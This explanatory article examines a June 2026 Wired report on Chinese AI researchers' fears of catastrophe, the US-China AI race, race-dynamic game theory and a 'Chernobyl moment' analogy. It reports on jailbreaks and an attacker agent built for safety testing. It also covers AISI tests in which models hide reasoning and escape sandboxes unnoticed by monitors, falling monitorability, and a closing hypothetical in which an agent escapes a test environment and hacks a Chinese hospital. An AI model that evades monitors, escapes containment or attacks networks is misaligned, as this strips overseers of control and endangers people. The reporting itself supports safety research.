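# What Chinese AI researchers told Wired about catastrophic risk in June 2026, and how it compares with US concerns

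## What did Wired report, and who said what?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that the technology does harm on the scale of a whole society or worse, up to human extinction. Some researchers worry about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks. Others worry more about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both groups think rivalry makes these risks worse, because each competitor feels pressure to cut safety work for fear that the other will get ahead. This pressure is called a race dynamic, and people usually mean the race between the United States and China.

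In late June 2026 the technology magazine Wired published an article by Will Knight on how the AI race between the US and China looks from Beijing. Knight reported from the eighth annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Chinese researchers there voiced a fear that American researchers have also expressed, that the race could end in catastrophe. This account relies on independent reports of Knight's article, not the article itself, so it covers only his main claim and a few quoted phrases.

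Experts told Wired that competition without cooperation carries cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both superpowers, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), a short newsletter item of 25 June. This claim is narrower than much of what people have since made of it. It concerns cyber risk, and it is about competition *without cooperation*, which leaves open the possibility that the two countries could keep competing if they also worked together on safety. *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a longer retelling from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, says in its section on the dangers that the greatest fears concern cybersecurity and that the participants did not have in mind the machine rebellion shown in films.

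### The conference

The conference opened on 12 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and ran for two days. According to BAAI's press release, carried by Barchart (2026), more than 10,000 people attended on site and over 5 million online, including more than 200 leading scholars and over 40 chief executives, founders and chief scientists of AI companies. The online figure deserves some caution because it comes from the host. In *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, written for the state-run site China.org.cn, Liu (2026) counted 25 seminars and 200 talks and dialogues. The conference is prominent enough that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given a keynote at an earlier one.

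The release lists AI safety as one of several themes on the programme, alongside robotics and education. Much of the rest concerned AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little human direction. In a live podcast session, Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI's board, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, discussed the opportunities and risks of deploying such agents in large numbers, and how human civilisation and AI systems might coexist.

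BAAI also launched four AI agents of its own at the opening, including one for safety testing. According to *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026), in the newspaper China Securities Journal, this agent acts as an attacker. It looks for weaknesses that would lead other AI agents to reveal dangerous biological knowledge or help design a harmful protein, so that developers can prepare for attacks as well as respond to them. Of the other three, one helps doctors read heart scans, one is a personal assistant, and one, AREX, carries out scientific research, from reading the literature to writing the paper.

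Panellists at a roundtable on the large models that underlie such products discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. People who fear loss of control tend to watch this cycle closely, because each round could leave humans with less time and less understanding to check the result. The panel included BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan; Zhu Jun and Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua University; Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo project at the electronics company Xiaomi; and Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to BAAI's press release, the participants agreed that self-evolving AI may become a catalyst for future advances. The release mentions no misgivings, but the panellists may well have voiced some that a press release would be likely to leave out.

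On the morning the conference opened, Chow (2026) also described self-improving AI as a prize that China and the US were racing to reach, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, published in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The American company Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up.

Two American winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, gave the keynotes. Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented the public-key cryptography that protects internet traffic, attended in person and spoke about AI and security. Liu reports that he predicted machines would do all the work by the middle of the century, if not sooner, and that people would be unable to manage without them. Diffie apparently did not mean this as a warning. In a conversation with Li Chaozhuo, a security researcher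 at BAAI, he expressed optimism that humans and AI would come to understand each other better over time. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), spoke by video link and said the method would be central to truly autonomous, self-improving AI systems. Liu does not report either speaker discussing catastrophe in the keynotes.

Spider's Web, which follows Wired's story, presents the threats from advanced models as one of the conference's main topics, while BAAI's release and the Chinese press describe an event mostly about progress and products. These accounts need not conflict, since a programme of 200 talks has room for both, and a reporter who interviews people will hear things that organisers leave out of a release. Knight's interviews are good evidence that some researchers at a leading Chinese conference hold these fears and will tell a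 foreign journalist so. They are much weaker evidence about the other speakers, and weaker still about Chinese AI research as a whole.

### Two phrases and their speakers

Two phrases from the article have had a life of their own, and retellings often run them together.

One Chinese researcher compares the AI race to "driving faster and faster while the road gets narrower and the fog gets thicker." Angus quotes the remark in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion post from the month after the Wired article, but gives neither the researcher's name nor an institution. None of the independent reports found names the researcher either. The speaker's identity matters because the remark would mean something different from the head of a laboratory in the race than from a professor who studies AI governance.

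The second phrase is "Chernobyl moment", after the 1986 reactor accident. It means an AI accident that does great harm and destroys public trust in the technology for years. Semafor attributes the remark that AI does not need such a moment to "an MIT scientist". Spider's Web identifies the scientist as Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who took part in the conference remotely and spoke to Wired.

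Casper is a safety researcher. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor profile on a Singapore government site, lists work on technical AI governance, a research residency at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a writing contribution to the *International AI Safety Report*, and a then-unfinished doctorate at MIT. Casper has since completed the doctorate and, in an interview with Shapira, host of the debate show *Doom Debates*, advocated a halt to research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. Even Shapira, who wants a pause in AI development, balked at that. The Chernobyl remark therefore comes from a committed participant in the Western debate on AI safety, and it would be odd to treat it as a finding about China.

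Some readers have nevertheless attributed the "Chernobyl" comparison to Chinese researchers. Angus, a former member of the Canadian parliament, opens a blog post by saying that Wired had reported growing concern among Chinese researchers about a "Chernobyl" moment in the race to create superhuman intelligence. But the phrase came from Casper, an MIT researcher, and Semafor summarises the warning as one about cybersecurity. Spider's Web names Casper, but its introduction attributes the comparison to experts from both countries. A Chinese researcher may have said something similar to Knight, but Casper is the only person these reports identify, by name or institution, as having made the remark.

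Who said what matters when comparing the fears of Chinese and American researchers. If an American's words are attributed to Chinese researchers, the resulting agreement between the two groups is not evidence that they share the same concerns. The Chernobyl comparison was also not new. Earlier in 2026, Futurism's *Blast Radius* relayed reporting by The Economist that AI industry leaders were already worried about a Chernobyl-style event. The image of the road and the fog is better evidence of how a Chinese researcher describes the risk, even though the researcher is unnamed.

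### How close the race was

Talk of an AI race in mid-2026 presupposes that US and Chinese frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, were close in capability. The Chinese companies that build such models were modest about their position at the start of the year. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that, at a summit in Beijing in January, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tang Jie of the company Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening.

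By summer the mood had changed. Semafor wrote in June that Zhipu's latest model had closed the gap with the top American ones, and that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, hoped to at least double the size of every department. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), a July report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, used the more cautious "narrows". Neither report measures the gap, and "closed" is a strong word for a newsletter to use in passing. It seems safest to say that China's best models were behind the American ones in June 2026, but close enough for companies on both sides to feel pressure from each other.

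The two countries' companies also tend to release their models differently. Chinese developers have won much of their growing market share with open-weight models (often called "open-source" in news reports), whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers and sell access. This difference matters a lot for misuse, because a company that sells access can watch for abuse and cut off one customer or all of them, but can't do either once it has published the weights.

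The Chinese companies lacked computing power. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips, which developers use to train and run large models. The Decoder reported that executives at the January summit named these export controls and limited computing capacity as their main obstacles. They estimated that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and said this forced them to use their capacity on current projects.

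From the Chinese side, the chip controls look like part of a longer campaign. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview republished by a research centre at Fudan University, dates the start to the first Trump administration, which put the telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist. It then follows the pressure through the Biden years to reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models outright. The outlet is openly partisan about this and describes American alarm as close to panic, but the sequence helps explain why a Chinese researcher might doubt an American offer to cooperate.

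The controls have not been uniform. At one point the Trump administration made Nvidia's H20 chip available to China, and China declined to buy it. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, treats the refusal as a sign that China is not racing towards human-level AI at any cost, since a country in such a race would take every chip it could get. The argument is fair but weak, because a government that wanted to build up its own chip industry would also turn down a rival's product, even if it were racing as hard as it could.

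Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, notes that restrictions on computing power can also undermine safety more directly, by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. It is unclear how large this effect is, because a laboratory with more chips might use them to train a bigger model instead.

### The American order of 12 June

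During the conference, Washington extended export controls from chips to AI models. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The two have similar technical foundations, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards, including limits on sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. The company had warned that without these safeguards Fable 5 could do serious damage in the wrong hands.

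Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was early morning in Beijing on the second day of the conference. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Chow notes that the order was the first export control to target specific AI models.

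The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws that were already public, and that other available models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a way to bypass its safeguards broadly in the end, but it objected that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, and the government did not publish the evidence that would let outsiders judge.

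Knight's article appeared while the order was still in force, so a reader in late June would have had it in mind. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and access began to return the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Anthropic said it hoped this might become the beginning of a template for global coordination on AI, though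 the partners Bove names are all American.

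## What does the image of a narrowing, foggy road claim?

The unnamed Chinese researcher who described drivers speeding up on a narrowing road in thickening fog seems to be making at least three claims: AI development is accelerating, the margin for error is shrinking, and developers can see less and less of what their own systems do. The researcher may have meant something else, but this reading is useful because there is separate evidence on each claim, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

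Most of that evidence dates from autumn 2026, several months after the researcher spoke. It can help show whether the description was accurate, but not what grounds the researcher had for it in June.

### Speed

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person an hour in only minutes, so the horizon measures the task's difficulty rather than how long the model runs.

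In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Steady doubling would support the claim of driving "faster and faster" only in a weak sense, because each doubling adds more than the last. But the doubling time has also become shorter. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR's older estimate was seven months, or about a threefold increase per year. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. The post put the pace at tenfold already and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed as of November.

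One likely cause is that AI now does some of the work of AI research. METR studied this with access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. This looks like an early stage of the recursive self-improvement that the Beijing panel discussed. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

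The time horizon has known weaknesses as a measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend look steeper than it was. It affects the recent part much less, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025. If anything, the correction strengthens the case that progress has sped up.

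*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested another weak point, METR's practice of treating its human completion times as exact. The trend was more reliable than the individual horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

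It's less clear that the trend holds outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that it might not be general. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has tried some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

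Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further by comparing METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do the companies' own research work. Naam calculates that, at a stricter standard of 80 percent success, extrapolations of the chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This is a serious objection to reading the chart as a countdown to machines that can do any job, but a weaker objection to the researcher's image. The main warning in the Wired article concerned cybersecurity, and much of that work is easy to check because an attack on software either works or fails.

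### Fog

A developer can monitor an AI agent by checking its actions, such as the commands it runs, or the reasoning text it writes while planning them. In practice, a second AI model usually does the checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

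AISI has measured, model by model, several properties that monitoring depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report dated 2 December, concludes that many are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same findings for a wider audience.

The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that when AISI stopped models from writing out their working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning text when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do this over very long texts.

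AISI also instructed models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, one recent model escaped unnoticed in just under half of the attempts it made, at least three times the rate of earlier models. However, AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, the model refused to try in most runs, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required complicated steps. All these tests show what models can do on request, but AISI has no figures on how often they do such things unprompted in ordinary use.

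The companies report much the same. Google has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to Ifeng, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. At OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better initial training and some design changes make models better at reasoning without writing it down, and that later stages of training can give models more control over what they do write. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers scale them up. This conclusion is more credible because a company has little to gain from publishing it about its own products.

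The fog is the best supported part of the image after the speed, and arguably better supported than the speed, since the testers and the developers whose models they test agree about it. But Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Developers are losing the ability to confirm that a model is safe, which matters most if the model is unsafe.

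### The narrowing road

The margin for error is much harder to test. It depends on how much damage a failure could do and how well people could prevent or contain it, and the second has no widely used scale like the time horizon. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show what a precise version of the claim would look like. Their model has a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate as safety research and institutions improve. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI system is above that threshold, so the road narrows when capability grows faster than safety. But Fudenberg and Koh assume the threshold rather than measure it, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure it.

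The remaining evidence is indirect and points both ways. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. In that respect the road got wider. However, the testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, and a delay of several hours is only modest reassurance when the safeguards are holding back more dangerous capabilities.

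Support for the claim that the road is narrowing comes mostly from arguments. As AISI's primer notes, the potential harm from a mistake grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, and companies are giving agents more access and higher-stakes tasks. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the same week as the Wired article, R. David Edelman, who was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, worries about an incident such as a downed aircraft, in which an AI system played a part that nobody can explain. Leaders would have less time than before to talk and calm things down. This scenario is plausible and close to what "margin for error" ordinarily means, but it isn't a measurement. The direct evidence that the road is narrowing is weak, and a reader who finds the whole image persuasive probably accepts this part because the speed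 and the fog are convincing.

### Why drivers who see the danger do not brake

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered what became a standard explanation for why nobody slows down, even if researchers on both sides see the danger. Its small mathematical model of a race dynamic does not assume that anyone is malicious or foolish.

Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

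A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In an example with μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams compete without knowing how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so its expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team already had a one in two chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so its expected loss is ε/2. Both teams keep lowering their safety until the gain and loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(2e), or one half in this example. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

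So the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams chose complete safety, each would win half the time, with an expected payoff of 0.5. At the equilibrium, each still wins half the time, but half of those wins are disasters, so its expected payoff falls to 0.25.

If one team returns to complete safety while the other carries on, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and its payoff falls again, to 0.125. The risk of disaster falls only from 50 percent to about 44, because the reckless team wins the other seven times in eight. A team in this position has no good reason to slow down first, even if it sees the danger clearly.

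Less enmity lowers the equilibrium risk. It is 33 percent at e = 0.75 and zero at e = 0.5, where losing to a careful rival is tolerable enough that cutting corners isn't worth it. Adding teams raises the risk. With five teams, full enmity and the same ignorance, it is 80 percent.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

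| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more if it is weak, because it can't win otherwise. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a team of capability x chooses s = x/2, so even the strongest possible team is no more careful than either team was when it knew nothing.

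When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and it cuts safety only enough to make overtaking not worthwhile. Let Δ be its lead, s its safety level and e the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the weaker team would have to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. If the lead is zero, neither team takes any precautions.

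Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that more knowledge means more danger. They acknowledge later in the paper that this is a little too strong. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when both teams' capabilities are public (42 percent) than when each team knows only its own (56 percent).

The result on close races bears directly on June 2026, because in the model a small and well-known lead is about the worst combination. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" suggested that real developers were close to the case of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today companies publish test scores with almost every release, and the news in June was that the Chinese companies were catching up.

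### How far to trust the model

The model is useful for showing the direction of each effect, but its percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is even harder to measure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains μ as the difficulty of building powerful AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is high, talent and resources decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The percentages depend heavily on this unknown value. Doubling it removes the risk entirely if the teams are ignorant, as the last column of the table shows.

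Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It assumes that there is a single finish line and that only the winner's safety matters, but real companies release one AI model after another, and a developer in third place can cause an accident too. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how safe it is being. AISI's findings on monitoring give reason to doubt this, because a developer who sees less of what an AI system does may believe that s is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. The model accounts for drivers who see the danger and keep going but leaves out those who fail to brake because they can't see, and the image of fog suggests that there are some of both.

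A more basic problem is that each team chooses once and cannot respond to the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can adjust their speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and moving further above it never makes the disaster less likely.

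If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms settle into "pacing", developing only as fast as safety improves. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and the firms race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, but think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China.

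An example with invented numbers shows how much risk a profit-seeking firm may accept. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year when they race at full speed, safety advances at half that speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing then halves their profit growth to 5 percent a year. In the simplest version of the model, two evenly matched firms do better by pacing together than by racing together only if the risk of disaster is above about 5 percent a year. That is an enormous risk for everyone else, but a firm in the model loses only its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing becomes easier if firms also care about the harm to others.

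The two models differ on whether knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, knowledge is harmful because a team can use it only to decide how far to cut corners. When teams can respond to each other, each can also use it to make its own restraint depend on the other's. The later result seems a better guide to policy, since companies and governments do react to one another, and it supports openness about what laboratories have built but not yet released.

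Researchers also disagree about whether the threat of a larger catastrophe would make the racers stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not. If everyone suffers the disaster equally, whoever causes it, then its size doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting a rival move first. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion for high risks. The difference depends on what happens when one side stops. In their model, a leader who pauses lowers the danger, and a rival who fears disaster has its own reasons not to rush past. But if a rival would cause the disaster anyway, pausing achieves nothing. Which description fits the US and China depends partly on how each side reads the other's intentions.

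### Is there a race at all?

All this assumes that the two countries are racing along the same road, which some people who follow both of them deny. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, and Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive, both say there is no single race. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, explains in more detail on the Brookings podcast why he thinks the idea "flattens everything". American laboratories want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental work that people can. China, in Chan's view, mainly wants to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Some Chinese founders talk about AGI, but for most of them it isn't the main goal.

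Edelman agrees that the word "race" oversimplifies. Edelman says the idea of a race in the United States is mostly a justification that people attach to policies they already favour, because Americans respond well to competition. Edelman is less sure about China, describing the idea as more "baked into the dynamic" there, which makes it harder to call the race an American invention. Edelman adds that some people on both sides sincerely see a race.

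One could reply that sincerely believing in a race is enough to make it dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team chooses its safety level according to what it expects of its rival, and it can be wrong. Suppose again that μ = 1 and e = 1. One team thinks it is in a race and sets its safety at one half, while the other has no interest in racing and takes every precaution. The risk of disaster is 44 percent, as in the equivalent case of the lone driver who brakes, and not far below the 50 percent risk of a real race. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range also supports this reply, because expectations there determine whether the result is racing or pacing.

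Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, arguing in part that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Edelman raises the similar possibility that the American chip controls strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing and brought about a push for self-reliance that would otherwise have struggled to find support. Edelman doesn't claim to know whether this happened and thinks we may never find out.

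The reply shows that belief in a race is enough to create pressure, but if Edelman is right that this belief is largely an excuse in the United States, talking Americans out of it would change little. Chan suggests that the pressure to move fast might instead come from competition among the American laboratories themselves, which is driving spending on data centres and computing towards a trillion dollars a year. A laboratory that cuts its testing short to beat another laboratory in the same city takes the same risk as one that does it to beat China.

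## What would a "Chernobyl moment" in AI be?

A laboratory that cuts its testing short is more likely to have an accident, and "Chernobyl moment" refers to how severe that accident could be. Stephen Casper of MIT told Wired that almost everyone in AI could agree that the technology didn't need a Chernobyl moment. *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes Casper as saying that AI's harms are global and that new capabilities tend to spread eventually.

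Casper did not say what event would count as a "Chernobyl moment," as both Landymore and Spider's Web point out. The phrase "mass casualty event, or worse" comes from Landymore's headline, not from Casper. Both outlets take the comparison to cover the loss of trust as well as the disaster, which leaves open what sort of AI accident could cause both.

### What happened in 1986

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew of reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a safety test to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. For the test, they switched off several safety systems and ran the reactor at very low power, where its design made it unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped the reaction up, and the reactor exploded. Soviet engineers had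 seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the Chernobyl crew didn't know about it.

The authorities took about a day and a half to evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat. They announced the accident only on 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the radiation released at 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It cites estimates of premature deaths ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands. The accident also damaged trust in nuclear power far from Ukraine. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors.

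An AI accident would resemble Chernobyl to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- It does grave harm, meaning deaths or damage that takes years to repair.
- The harm crosses borders.
- People can tell that an AI system caused it.
- The people in charge had warnings, and then hid the accident or handled it badly.
- For years afterwards, many people distrust AI in general and not only the company responsible.

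An accident could be a Chernobyl moment only if it caused grave harm, was visibly linked to AI and led to a lasting loss of trust. Foreign victims and a cover-up made the loss of trust worse in 1986, but neither is necessary.

### A crash in the markets

Finance offers a precedent for computer programs that do damage by reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

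At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then quickly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

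At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 percent. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' prices minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them.

Those programs followed fairly simple rules, and financial authorities have since considered what AI might change. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that if many firms rely on the same few AI models and suppliers, they may all buy or sell at once. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it without being told to.

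An AI version of the flash crash might begin with a forged report that a large bank is failing. Trading agents at a hundred funds, built on the same two or three models, process the report within seconds, reach the same conclusion and sell. The programs that would normally buy pull out of the market, as many did in 2010, and prices fall far enough that funds trading with borrowed money have to sell too. Circuit breakers halt trading on the stock exchanges, but some other markets don't have them. If the bank's depositors and lenders panic before anyone can show that the report is false, the bank may really fail.

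Nearly all the harm in this scenario depends on the final step. Without it, the result is an afternoon of market disruption and many cancelled trades. A crash would spread across borders easily, but its link to AI would probably be hard for the public to see. Five years after the flash crash, US prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house near London with contributing to it, and economists still argue about how large his role was. Automated trading continued after the crash. A market crash would probably have to turn into a banking crisis to count as a Chernobyl moment, and the public might then blame bankers at least as much as the software.

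### A hack mistaken for a state attack

Hacking is a more natural candidate, because the main fears in Knight's article concerned cybersecurity. Suppose an American developer gives an agent a difficult task inside a closed test environment. The agent gets out and, still working on the task, enters a company's network abroad and then several others, including one that belongs to a hospital group in China. The hospital group's security staff see a skilled, fast intruder who asks for no ransom, roughly what they would expect of a foreign intelligence service. They trace the activity to servers in the United States.

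The developer doesn't yet know that its agent has escaped its control. When Beijing complains, Washington truthfully denies involvement, but Beijing doesn't believe it. If hospital systems fail and patients die during a military stand-off between the two countries, China might retaliate for what it believes is an attack. The new US-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents, which Thorbecke (2026) describes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, would help only if the American side already knew the agent came from an American company.

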